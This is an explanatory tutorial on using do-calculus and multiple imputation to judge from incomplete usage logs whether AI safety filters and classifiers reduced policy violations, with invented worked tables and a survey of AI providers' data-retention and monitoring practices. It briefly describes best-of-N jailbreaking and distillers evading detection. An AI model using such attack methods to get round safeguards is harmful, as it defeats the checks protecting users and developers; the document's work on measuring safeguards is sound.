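# Estimating whether a deployed AI safety measure works from incomplete usage logs, with do-calculus and multiple imputation

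## The question: did the safety measure cause the fall in harm?

A *mitigation* is a change an AI developer makes to reduce a model's harmful behaviour. It may be a filter on the model's answers, a rule that routes risky requests to a weaker model, or a retrained version of the model. *Usage logs* are the records a deployed AI service stores as people use it, including conversations, account data, safety flags, and settings such as which filter was on. The usual sign of harm in a log is a *violation*, a model response that breaks the developer's stated policy.

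Whether a mitigation reduced violations is a causal question, and it is hard to answer from usage logs because nobody assigned the mitigation at random and many records are missing. One approach combines do-calculus with multiple imputation. Do-calculus is a set of rules, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, for expressing the effect of an intervention, where possible, in terms of quantities that an analyst can compute from observed data. Multiple imputation fills each gap in the data several times with random draws from a model, so that the final answer reflects the uncertainty about what is missing. Karvanen (2014), in *Estimating complex causal effects from incomplete observational data*, combined the two into a single procedure and demonstrated it on simulated data unrelated to AI.

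### Why there may be nothing but logs

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts mitigations into five types: limits on what a model knows or can do, training that shapes how it responds, systems that detect and block bad usage, controls on who gets access, and help for outside defenders. Developers usually combine several of these. If a developer randomly assigned a new layer to individual conversations, it would need little causal theory to estimate the layer's effect, but many releases are not randomized this way.

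Sometimes the developer switches the measure on for everyone at once, so the only traffic without it is from before the switch. In October 2026 Anthropic announced the results of new safeguards against distillers, who train rival models on the output of its model Claude. The amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). A fall that large is hard to attribute to chance, but some of it could have come from distillers who moved to another company's model in the same weeks, or who learned to escape detection and were no longer counted. Ordinary users change their habits too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists as a major concern that any release shifts the mix of prompts, especially if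 people adapt to what the new model can do.

In other cases developers apply the measure only to some traffic, and they tend to choose the traffic that worries them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts the company has assessed as higher risk. Anthropic selects by content. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier (a small automated system that sorts text) that checks requests to the model Fable 5. When the classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. At launch this covered almost all biology queries.

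Selection can also determine which users a safety measure does not cover. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the classifiers did not cover exchanges with contractors for 11 months. Comparing this traffic with the public's filtered traffic would mix the effect of the filter with every other difference between the two groups, however large the sample.

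Laboratory tests avoid this problem because the tester decides which version of a model gets which prompt. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that companies should publish evaluations from before and after mitigation. Comparing the two measures the effect of an intervention, but only on the test prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its benchmark conversations as deliberately difficult and states that error rates on them "are not representative of average production traffic".

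A safety measure's effect on a test set can differ widely from its effect in live traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses falling short of the company's standards by an estimated 65% in challenging mental-health conversations in live traffic. On a test set of more than 1,000 hard conversations, the share of such responses fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of 89%. Part of the difference may come from how the company measured each figure, but even with perfect measurement, the update would have a separate effect for each population of conversations.

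### What "works" can mean

An *estimand* is the exact quantity that an analyst sets out to estimate. "Did it work?" does not name one.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports rates of misbehaviour per 100,000 assistant turns. A *grader*, which can be a person but in this paper is another language model, labels only the final assistant turn for each kind of misbehaviour. A developer could instead count conversations with at least one violation, or users who meet at least one in a week. The choice of denominator changes the numbers a good deal. OpenAI estimated that signs of psychosis or mania appeared in ChatGPT among 0.07% of weekly users but in 0.01% of messages. For signs of emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%.

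A mitigation can also change one rate without changing another. Suppose 1,000 users receive ten responses each, and 50 of them get four violations each. That makes 200 violations in 10,000 responses, or 2%. A filter that replaces every violation after a user's first with a refusal would leave 50 violations, so the rate per response would fall to 0.5%. The share of users who receive a violation would stay at 5%.

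The answer also depends on which events are counted. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) separates violations that an AI agent attempts from violations that take effect. In one condition, Llama 3.1 had an attempt rate of 82% and an effect rate of 41%, because guardrails outside the model stopped the other attempts. An analyst counting violations that took effect would credit the guardrails with halving the problem, but one counting attempts might find no change and would worry about what happens if a guardrail fails.

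None of these quantities measures harm in the world. A log may record that a model gave dangerous instructions or refused to, but not whether the user followed the instructions or found the same text elsewhere after a refusal. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) calls real-world visibility into the effects of AI systems "negligible", and adds that companies keep even the logs from outside researchers. A fall in violations is evidence of a fall in harm only to the extent that violations lead to harm, and support for that link has to come from outside the log.

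Developers also tend to introduce several mitigations at once. OpenAI retrained the model in the same period that it widened access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it launched GPT-6 Astra a year later with new training against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), a stricter boundary for users flagged as high risk, and broad monitoring for misaligned behaviour. In testing, developers can examine such measures singly or in combination, and the Frontier Model Forum describes both practices. But if every measure starts on the same day for the same users, no logged conversation has one measure without the others, and the log alone can provide evidence only about their combined effect.

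### An invented example

In a made-up example with round numbers, a chatbot service has logged 100,000 conversations, 20,000 from accounts the developer rates as high-risk and 80,000 from accounts it rates as low-risk. A filter is on for 16,000 conversations in each tier. The outcome is whether the user received a violation at any point in the conversation. The estimand compares the share of conversations with a violation if the filter were on for all 100,000 with the share if it were off for all of them.

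| Account tier | Filter | Conversations | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | on | 16,000 | 800 | 5% |
| High-risk | off | 4,000 | 400 | 10% |
| Low-risk | on | 16,000 | 80 | 0.5% |
| Low-risk | off | 64,000 | 640 | 1% |
| Both tiers | on | 32,000 | 880 | 2.75% |
| Both tiers | off | 68,000 | 1,040 | 1.53% |

In each tier, the violation rate with the filter on is half the rate with it off. An analyst who ignores the tiers sees only the bottom two rows, where the rate is 2.75% with the filter on and 1.53% with it off, so the filter appears to raise the violation rate by 80%.

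The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is misleading because high-risk accounts supply half of the conversations with the filter on and only 6% of those with it off. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It can just as easily make a mitigation look better than it is. If the developer had started with trusted users and switched on a useless filter for 64,000 low-risk and 4,000 high-risk conversations, the log would show harm rates of 1.53% with the filter on and 5.5% with it off, an apparent cut of 72%.

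Causal inference handles the problem by distinguishing between setting a variable to x by intervention, written *do(x)*, and observing that it equals x. Here F is the filter and V is a violation. P(V = 1 | F = on) is the violation rate among conversations where the filter happened to be on, which is 2.75%. P(V = 1 | do(F = on)) is the rate that would result if the developer switched the filter on for every conversation, whatever the account. The estimand above compares the rates under do(F = on) and do(F = off), whereas the raw comparison uses observed rates. If account risk is the only thing that distorts the raw comparison, the violation rate would be 1.4% with the filter on for every conversation and 2.8% with it off.

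Account risk is a *confounder*, a common cause of the mitigation and the outcome. A high-risk account makes the developer more likely to apply the filter and the user more likely to draw out a violation. A *mediator* is a variable through which the mitigation acts. For instance, when Anthropic's biology classifier fires and a weaker model takes over, the choice of answering model is a mediator. Comparing conversations with the same account risk removes the distortion from that confounder, but comparing only conversations that the same model answered would remove much of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

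The analyst first draws a *causal graph*, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means a direct effect. In the example, arrows run from account risk to the filter, from account risk to violations, and from the filter to violations. The graph contains no numbers or formulas. Karvanen stresses that the analyst only needs to know whether X affects Y, Y affects X, or neither affects the other. Sometimes the order of events settles this.

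This knowledge has to come from outside the data, and the conclusion depends on it. Suppose the developer rates an account as high-risk only after the filter has blocked it a few times, and the rating then provokes some users into trying harder. The table could be identical, but the tier would now be a mediator. The raw comparison would then be the right one (if nothing else confounded it), and the filter would have raised violations by 80%. We could distinguish the two cases by finding out when the developer assigned the ratings, but not by logging more data on the same three variables.

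### Gaps in the record

Every conversation in the example has a tier, a filter setting and a label for violations. Real logs are missing many of these values, for reasons that include retention policies. A *response indicator*, R, equals 1 when the log holds a value and 0 when the value is missing. If nobody graded a conversation, R for its violation label is 0. The valid ways to handle missing values depend on what affects R.

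Values are *missing completely at random* when R is unrelated to anything in the data, observed or not, for example when a disk failure wipes the labels of a random 1% of conversations. They are *missing at random* (MAR) when R depends only on observed data, for example when the developer records every account's risk tier and grades all conversations from high-risk accounts but only a random tenth of the rest. They are *missing not at random* (MNAR) when R depends on unobserved data, possibly the missing value itself, for example when users delete conversations in which the chatbot gave them something forbidden.

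"Missing at random" (MAR) is a misleading name, since MAR gaps can be highly systematic. In the example, the true violation rate over all 100,000 conversations is 1.92%. Under the grading scheme just described, the rate among graded conversations alone would be about 4.5%, because high-risk accounts dominate them. The analyst can correct for this because the log records the tier of every ungraded conversation. If users instead deleted half of all conversations with a violation, the rate among the rest would be just under 1%, and the analyst could not detect the loss from the remaining labels. Karvanen concludes that when data are missing not at random, the analyst needs external information on why the values are missing.

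### The order of the work

Karvanen breaks the procedure into seven steps, and the worked example adds a check on the missing data before imputation. The steps are grouped by purpose below.

1. Graph: draw the causal graph, then extend it with the response indicators and with how the developer sampled the data.
2. Identification: check whether the estimand is *identifiable*, meaning computable in principle from the distribution of the observed data, given the graph. If it is, use do-calculus to write it in observable quantities.
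3. Missing data: work out from the extended graph what each response indicator depends on, and so whether the gaps are MAR.
4. Imputation: fill the gaps several times with random draws from a model, which yields several completed datasets.
5. Estimation: in each completed dataset, fit statistical models for the quantities that the identification formula calls for, combine them into an estimate of the effect, and pool the estimates across the datasets.

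## Do-calculus: expressing an intervention in observable quantities

In the running example, the analyst uses do-calculus to separate the filter's effect from the effect of account risk. At each step, the analyst deletes certain arrows from the causal graph and checks whether two variables could still be statistically related.

### Reading independence off a graph

A path is any sequence of arrows linking two variables, whatever direction the arrows point. Whether a path carries an association depends on the variables between its ends.

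In a *chain* such as filter → refusal → harm, the filter and harm are associated because the filter affects harm through refusal, but the association along this path disappears among conversations with the same refusal status. In a *fork* such as filter ← account risk → violation, the filter and violation are associated because account risk affects both, and this association disappears among accounts with the same risk.

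Conditioning on a *collider*, a variable with two arrows pointing into it, can instead create an association between its causes. Suppose a service sends a conversation to human review only if a classifier flags it or the user complains. Flags and complaints each occur in 10% of conversations, independently of each other. Among reviewed conversations, 10% of the flagged ones have a complaint, but all of the unflagged ones do, because only a complaint could have sent them to review. An analyst who looked only at reviewed conversations would find a strong negative association between flags and complaints, though neither affects the other.

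*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) combines these cases into one definition. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path has a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or if it has a collider and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it *d-separates* them, and X and Y are independent given Z in any distribution that fits the graph.

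### The three rules

Pearl models each variable as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. The intervention do(x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. In the graph, this deletes all arrows into X. For the filter, this means replacing the routing code with a single line that switches the filter on.

The rules apply to any sets of variables X, Y, Z and W that do not overlap. X and W can be empty.

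1. Dropping an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X.
2. Exchanging an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
3. Dropping an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows into Z. (If some members of Z are ancestors of W in the graph without the arrows into X, the arrows into those members stay.)

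Rule 1 applies ordinary conditional independence to the world after the intervention. In Rule 2, deleting the arrows out of Z removes its effects, so any remaining connection between Z and Y is confounding. If none remains, observing z and setting it give the same distribution of Y. In Rule 3, deleting the arrows into Z removes the confounding and leaves only the routes by which Z affects Y. If there are none, setting Z does not change Y. The exception in brackets is needed because observing something downstream of Z also gives information about Z's causes, which the test would not account for if the arrows from those causes were deleted.

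Huang and Valtorta (2006) show in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* that Rule 1 is redundant, because applying Rule 2 and then Rule 3 gives the same result whenever Rule 1 applies.

### Back-door adjustment

Write T for the account tier, F for the filter and V for a violation. The arrows are T → F, T → V and F → V. The derivation has three steps:

1. P(v | do(f)) = Σ_t P(v | do(f), t) P(t | do(f)), by ordinary probability.
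2. P(t | do(f)) = P(t), by Rule 3. Without the arrow into F, the only path between F and T runs through the collider V, which blocks it. In plain terms, switching a filter on does not change which accounts are high-risk.
3. P(v | do(f), t) = P(v | f, t), by Rule 2. Without the arrow out of F, the only path between F and V is the fork at T, and conditioning on T blocks it.

The result is the back-door formula:

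P(v | do(f)) = Σ_t P(v | f, t) P(t)

Every term on the right comes from the log. High-risk accounts produce 20% of conversations and low-risk accounts 80%, so with the filter on for everyone, the violation rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%. With it off for everyone, the rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%, which gives a ratio of 0.50. Unlike the raw comparison, which weights the tiers by how often each got the filter, the formula weights them by their share of all conversations.

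The same formula holds for any set of variables that meets Pearl's *back-door criterion*, which requires that no member of the set is a descendant of the treatment and that the set blocks every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. The direct causes of the treatment always meet this criterion, so the analyst can adjust for them if the log records them all. AI developers can identify these causes more easily than epidemiologists, who rarely know everything that went into a doctor's choice of drug. The rule that decides which conversations get a filter is usually code, so a developer can read its inputs there instead of guessing at users' motives.

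Some of those inputs may not need to be stored. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) proves that certain variables that are fully determined by their direct causes can go unobserved without any loss of identifiability. A risk tier that the service computes from logged account fields is a plausible candidate.

### The front-door formula

Suppose the log records neither the account tiers nor the confounder, the user's intent, U, which affects both who gets the filter, F, and who causes harm, H. The log then has no set of variables that satisfies the back-door criterion. Suppose also that the filter can affect harm only by making the service refuse a request, M, and that the log records refusals. The arrows are F → M → H, with U → F and U → H.

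Pearl showed that we can then estimate the effect using the mediator, without data on the confounder. Karvanen used the resulting formula in his simulated study. The derivation follows.

1. P(h | do(f)) = Σ_m P(h | do(f), m) P(m | do(f)), by ordinary probability.
2. P(m | do(f)) = P(m | f), by Rule 2. Without the arrow out of F, the only path from F to M is F ← U → H ← M, and the collider H blocks it.
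3. P(h | do(f), m) = P(h | do(f), do(m)), by Rule 2 in the other direction. Without the arrows into F and out of M, nothing connects M to H.
4. P(h | do(f), do(m)) = P(h | do(m)), by Rule 3. Once M has a fixed value, the filter has no remaining route to harm.
5. P(h | do(m)) = Σ_f′ P(h | f′, m) P(f′). This is back-door adjustment for the effect of refusal on harm, with F as the adjustment variable. The back-door path M ← F ← U → H passes through F, so conditioning on F blocks it.

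Putting the pieces together gives:

P(h | do(f)) = Σ_m P(m | f) Σ_f′ P(h | f′, m) P(f′)

Here f is the setting under study, and f′ ranges over both settings. The formula no longer contains the hidden variable U. It combines the filter's effect on refusals with the effect of refusals on harm, both of which can be estimated from the log.

Consider an invented log in which no refused conversation leads to harm.

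| Filter | Conversations | Refused | Not refused | Led to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 32,000 | 12,800 | 19,200 | 480 |
| off | 68,000 | 3,200 | 64,800 | 720 |

The raw harm rates are 1.5% with the filter on and 1.06% with it off, so the filter looks harmful. The front-door formula uses the harm rates among conversations without a refusal, which are 2.5% with the filter on and 1.11% with it off. Their average, weighted by the shares of filtered and unfiltered traffic, is 1.56%. Multiplying this average by the share of conversations without a refusal, 60% with the filter on and 95.3% with it off, gives harm rates of 0.93% and 1.48%. By this calculation, the filter cuts harm by 37%.

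That answer is right if refusals depend only on the filter and chance. But filters react to the prompt, which reflects what the user wants.

A filter that does nothing could also produce this table. In this account, hostile users hold 20,000 of the conversations, and the filter is on for 16,000 of those and for 16,000 of the other 80,000. The underlying model refuses 80% of hostile users' requests by itself and none of other users' requests. Where the model does not refuse, 10% of hostile users' conversations and 1% of other users' conversations lead to harm. These numbers reproduce every cell of the table, although the true reduction in harm is zero. Refusals are more common with the filter on only because hostile users are more common there.

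In this second account the graph has an extra arrow, U → M, which opens a back-door path from the filter to refusal and another from refusal to harm. Pearl's conditions for the front-door formula rule out both paths. Since the two accounts produce identical logs, no statistical method applied to the table could distinguish 37% from zero.

Separate experiments on each link of the front-door graph may not be enough to estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome. Karvanen, Tikka and Hyttinen (2020), in *Do-search*, checked variants of the graph against nine combinations of surveys and experiments, using salt and blood pressure as their example. When hidden causes affect both the treatment and the outcome, and also both the mediator and the outcome, none of the nine suffices. Only an experiment that sets the treatment and measures the outcome does. They use an extreme case to explain why two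 separate experiments can mislead. Suppose a hidden coin toss affects both links. On heads, the mediator copies the treatment and the outcome copies the mediator, and on tails each takes the opposite value. The two reversals cancel, so the treatment completely determines the outcome, yet an experiment on either link alone shows no effect. Likewise, a laboratory test showing that a filter raises refusals and a separate trial showing that refusals reduce harm are not enough to estimate how far the filter reduces harm.

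There is a more hopeful variant for AI logs in particular, because the software that decides on a refusal often sees nothing of the user except the text. If intent affects refusal only through a logged prompt, W, which the user wrote before the filter acted, the analyst can apply the front-door formula separately for each kind of prompt. Karvanen and colleagues give the formula for a recorded common cause:

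P(h | do(f)) = Σ_m,w P(w) P(m | f, w) Σ_f′ P(f′ | w) P(h | f′, m, w)

Front-door adjustment within each kind of prompt requires both refused and answered examples, with and without the filter. Some of these may be very rare if the classifier is good, because it refuses nearly all prompts of some kinds and almost none of others. The filter must also affect harm only through refusal, which is doubtful if users who encounter a filter rephrase and try again.

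### What an identification algorithm decides

Failing to find a derivation does not prove that none exists. The rules do not specify the order in which to apply them. Tikka and Karvanen (2018) point out in *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* that the rules also do not directly indicate whether an effect is identifiable.

Do-calculus is *complete*, meaning that if an effect is identifiable from the graph and the observed distribution, we can derive a formula for it using the rules of do-calculus and ordinary probability. Huang and Valtorta (2006) proved this, as did Shpitser and Pearl (2006) independently in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2006) extended the result to effects within a subgroup, such as the filter's effect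 among users who write in English. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) extended it further, to certain combinations of observational and experimental data.

Both 2006 proofs use an algorithm, so the analyst doesn't have to find a derivation by hand. The algorithm takes the graph, including its hidden variables, and the names of the treatment and the outcome, but no data. It returns either a formula in observable probabilities or FAIL, which means the effect is not identifiable.

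The version in Huang and Valtorta first sorts the recorded variables into groups whose members share hidden causes, directly or through a series of links. In the original front-door graph, F and H form one group, because intent affects both, and M forms another. With the filter fixed, the algorithm computes one factor for M and one for H. The factor for M is P(m | f). For H, the only route from F runs through M, which is outside the group that F and H share, so the algorithm can sum F out to get Σ_f′ P(h | f′, m) P(f′). Multiplying the two factors and summing over m gives the front-door formula.

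The extra arrow from intent to refusal puts all three variables in one group. The route from F through M to H then lies inside that group, so the algorithm cannot sum F out and returns FAIL.

Because the algorithm is complete, FAIL means that there are two models that fit the graph and agree on everything observable but disagree about the effect, as the two accounts of the refusal table do. It is not evidence that the filter has no effect. More logs of the same kind will not resolve the disagreement. Recording another variable might, as might running an experiment or adding an assumption about the size or form of the effects, which the graph does not contain.

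Do-search, the program in Karvanen, Tikka and Hyttinen's paper, accepts a mixture of surveys and experiments and searches directly over the rules of do-calculus. Any formula it returns is correct, but nobody has proved that the search is complete for every such mixture, so its failure to find a formula doesn't prove that none exists. *Causal Effect Identification from Multiple Incomplete Data Sources* (Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen, 2019) describes the usual way to settle such a case by constructing two models that agree on the available data but disagree on the effect.

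If an analyst wrongly leaves out the arrow from intent to refusal, any of these algorithms will return the front-door formula without warning that the graph is wrong.

### Positivity

There is a second way for a formula to fail, even with a correct graph. Back-door adjustment uses the violation rate in each tier both with the filter and without it, so both kinds of conversation must occur. This is the *positivity* condition, also called overlap:

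0 < P(F = on | T = t) < 1 for every tier t that occurs

Much of the theory assumes a stronger form of *positivity*. Pearl defines identifiability only for distributions in which every combination of values has a probability above zero, and the identification algorithms make the same assumption. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) shows that without positivity, the rules can yield a formula for an effect that the observed distribution does not determine.

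Analysts often don't need the full positivity condition. *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference* (Hwang, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives a sufficient condition for each rule. Rules 1 and 2 are valid if P(z, w | do(x)) > 0, and Rule 3 if P(w | do(x)) > 0. An analyst can collect these conditions while deriving a formula, and together they are sufficient for it. For the back-door formula, it is enough that the setting of interest has some chance of occurring in every tier. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) lists finding necessary conditions as an open problem.

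In AI services, the assignment rule is code. This makes confounding tractable, but the code is often deterministic, so these services can easily violate positivity. Anthropic's biology classifier had near-total coverage at launch, which left few unfiltered biology queries for comparison.

In a variant of the running example, the filter is on for all 20,000 conversations from high-risk accounts, and their violation rate is 5%. Low-risk accounts are unchanged. The Rule 2 step, which replaces P(v | do(off), high-risk) with P(v | off, high-risk), now fails because the second quantity is undefined when no high-risk conversations have the filter off.

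Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish deterministic from stochastic positivity and relate the distinction to identifiability and estimability. If a few high-risk accounts could have gone unfiltered this week but none did, the gap in the log is due to chance, and a longer log will probably fill it. A longer log won't fill the gap if the code always filters those accounts.

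An analyst can look for gaps by tabulating the filter setting within each tier. When there are many confounders, *How do causal assumptions work?* (2026) recommends propensity scores, which are estimated probabilities of treatment given the confounders. Reading the routing code is better still because it shows which gaps are permanent.

*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) notes that adjusting for more covariates may improve control of confounding but make positivity less likely to hold. If an analyst adjusts for every input to a deterministic filtering rule, there is no overlap anywhere, because the rule always filters or never filters each combination of inputs. Chen and Darwiche treat this as a formal contradiction between assuming positivity and assuming that a variable is fully determined by its causes.

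Learning the graph from the data can give misleading results here, because the filter setting is constant within each combination of inputs and so is trivially independent of violations there, however well the filter works. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) discusses the general problem that deterministic relations can produce independences that d-separation does not predict.

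### What a deterministic rule leaves identifiable

In the modified example, the log has filtered conversations from both tiers, so the violation rate with the filter on for everyone is still identifiable, at 1.4%. The current rate is 1.72%, so the developer can predict the effect of extending the filter to all low-risk accounts. But it cannot estimate the filter's effect so far, because that depends on how high-risk users would behave without it. The effect so far is usually what people have in mind when they ask whether a safety measure worked.

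The log still limits the possible answers. The unknown rate among unfiltered high-risk conversations must lie between 0% and 100%, so the overall rate with the filter off lies between 0.8% and 20.8%. The overall rate with the filter on is 1.4%, so the filter's effect could be anything from a 93% cut to a 75% increase. If the developer assumes that the filter never causes a violation that would not have happened without it, the unknown rate is at least 5%, the overall rate without the filter is at least 1.8%, and the cut is at least 22%. That last figure depends partly on the assumption, which the developer cannot test with this log.

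A fitted statistical model will usually fill the empty cell by extrapolating from low-risk accounts, and the result depends on what the model treats as constant. Among low-risk accounts, the filter lowers the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%. If it also halves the rate among high-risk accounts, the missing rate is 10% and the overall reduction is 50%. If it instead lowers the high-risk rate by half a percentage point, the missing rate is 5.5% and the overall reduction is 26%. Both models assume the same effect in the two tiers, one as a ratio and the other as a difference, and both fit the log perfectly.

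Sometimes a different adjustment set restores overlap. Hwang and colleagues give an example in which adjusting for either of two variables would block the back-door path, but positivity holds for only one of them. Similarly, a developer might filter all conversations in some countries and none in others. Adjusting for country then fails because no country has both filtered and unfiltered conversations. But if country affects violations only through the language of the conversation, adjusting for language is enough, and the log will contain both filtered and unfiltered conversations in Spanish. This assumes that nothing else about a country, such as its laws or mix of users, affects violations.

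The front-door formula can also work where back-door adjustment fails, and the reverse is possible too, as the same paper shows. The front-door formula never compares filtered with unfiltered conversations within a risk tier, but it requires every refusal status that can occur under the setting of interest to occur under the other setting as well. If only the filter can refuse, there are no refusals with the filter off, so this route cannot identify the effect of switching it on for everyone unless refusal is known to prevent the harm completely, which makes the missing term zero. Hwang and colleagues prove the general point with two models that generate the same observed distribution but give 0.1 and 0.4 for a quantity the formula needs.

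*Addressing an extreme positivity violation* (2025) applies a related idea to surgery and anaesthesia, using mediators to recover the effect only in groups where one treatment never occurs. The analyst must first find all such groups, which according to the paper may be hard when there are many confounders. Applied to a filter, the method would again require mediators free of hidden confounding, a requirement that intent tends to violate.

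Stronger assumptions about the data can make a treatment effect identifiable even when there is no overlap. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* proves this for several settings, including designs that use a threshold in the assignment rule.

The remaining option is to change the estimand. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) states that an effect can be learned only for the kinds of case in which the treatment can be observed. In the modified example, the developer can report that the filter halves the violation rate among low-risk accounts, from 1% to 0.5%, and make no estimate for other accounts.

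The developer can also estimate the effect of changing how often the filter is on, without forcing it on or off for everyone. *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (2026) uses such *stochastic interventions* because they avoid treatment values with no support in the data, and so need only a relative form of positivity. If the developer doubled the odds of filtering in each tier, the probability of filtering would rise from one in five to one in three for low-risk accounts and stay at one for high-risk accounts. The overall violation rate would fall from 1.72% to about 1.67%. This prediction uses no unfiltered high-risk conversations, and it does not measure the filter's effect on high-risk accounts.

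## Why the logs are incomplete

The worked examples so far used tables without gaps. In a real service, the developer never stores some conversations, deletes others after a month, and loses more when users clear their history. Whether an analyst can correct for a gap depends on its cause, which may be the type of customer, a user's choice, the age of the record, or the content of the conversation.

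How much of a record is lost also matters. In its API documentation, OpenAI distinguishes customer content, such as prompts and responses, from system data, such as account information and usage statistics. If a developer deletes the text of a conversation but keeps a row with the date, account and filter setting, the violation label is missing but the analyst still knows that the conversation took place. If the developer also deletes the row, the analyst may not know the total number of conversations, which is needed to calculate the violation rate.

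### Customers whose conversations the developer does not store

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days. Anthropic also deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days in most cases, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* If a customer has a *zero data retention* agreement, the developer keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing their requests.

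Customers with zero data retention are not a random sample. OpenAI has to approve each one, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the option never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans. Demand is strongest where data are sensitive. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many enterprises, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that came with data retention. A log of business traffic is therefore likely to under-represent banks and hospitals, whose staff probably break the usage policy at a different rate from the users of a start-up's chatbot.

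How long a provider keeps data also depends on the product. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them, whatever the customer's retention agreement. OpenAI stores nothing from its audio transcription service.

If zero retention depended only on industry and product, both of which the developer knows, the missing labels would be MAR. But the analyst would still need some logged conversations from each industry. If every bank has an agreement, the log contains no information about how bank staff use the model, and the analyst faces the same lack of overlap as with accounts the service always filters.

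A provider can also start logging a customer because it suspects misuse. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention on particular models from specific customers when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep whatever its classifiers detect as a potential violation. Anthropic's *Covered Models* similarly allows the company to end a temporary zero-retention arrangement in response to misuse. If logged violations rose after such a decision, part of the rise would come from the added logging.

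### Logs that customers hold

Some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slightly different wordings of the same request, hoping the model will answer one. A classifier that checks each request separately can miss the pattern, and under zero retention no text remains for a later check. During 2026, both companies looked for ways to monitor such patterns without holding the customer's data.

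OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. The system runs automated checks across related interactions, which stay on the customer's infrastructure or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), when the system flags a conversation, the company's staff see only the alert's category and severity. The exception is images of suspected child sexual abuse, which the company keeps for review because US law requires it to report them.

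OpenAI began a phased rollout to API customers on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective. Convective adds that the system writes an interaction to the customer's storage only if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it, and that the record expires after 30 days, so even the customer's copy may be incomplete.

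From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, even for business customers who had zero retention on older ones. On 1 September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer's staff. Until this was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention.

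*Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the rollout began on 23 November. Two days later, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described the system as a public beta, with support for Microsoft's cloud still to come. The alerts contain no prompts or responses, and Anthropic's staff cannot review the conversations behind them. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data never leave its environment.

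Alerts are a poor substitute for violation labels, because an alert can be triggered by what a user attempted, regardless of how the model responded. If a new filter blocks every dangerous request but attackers keep trying, violations fall to zero while the number of alerts may not change. If the developer also makes the detector more sensitive that month, alerts will rise.

To measure violations, customers could grade their own stored conversations and send the developer only the totals for each filter setting. Conversations shared for other reasons would be an unrepresentative sample. OpenAI expects customers to share content when they appeal, explain legitimate activity or support an investigation, so the shared conversations will mostly be disputed or serious cases.

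### What users delete or withhold

When a consumer deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* Users can decide to delete a chat after seeing the answer, so the gaps can be MNAR. In the earlier example, users deleted forbidden material, which made the service look safer than it was. If users mostly delete harmless but embarrassing questions about their health, the log makes the service look more dangerous than it is. The remaining chats do not show in which direction the log is biased.

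Users choose an incognito chat before they type anything, so their choice depends on what they plan to ask. Anthropic deletes business customers' incognito chats within 30 days unless its systems flag a policy violation.

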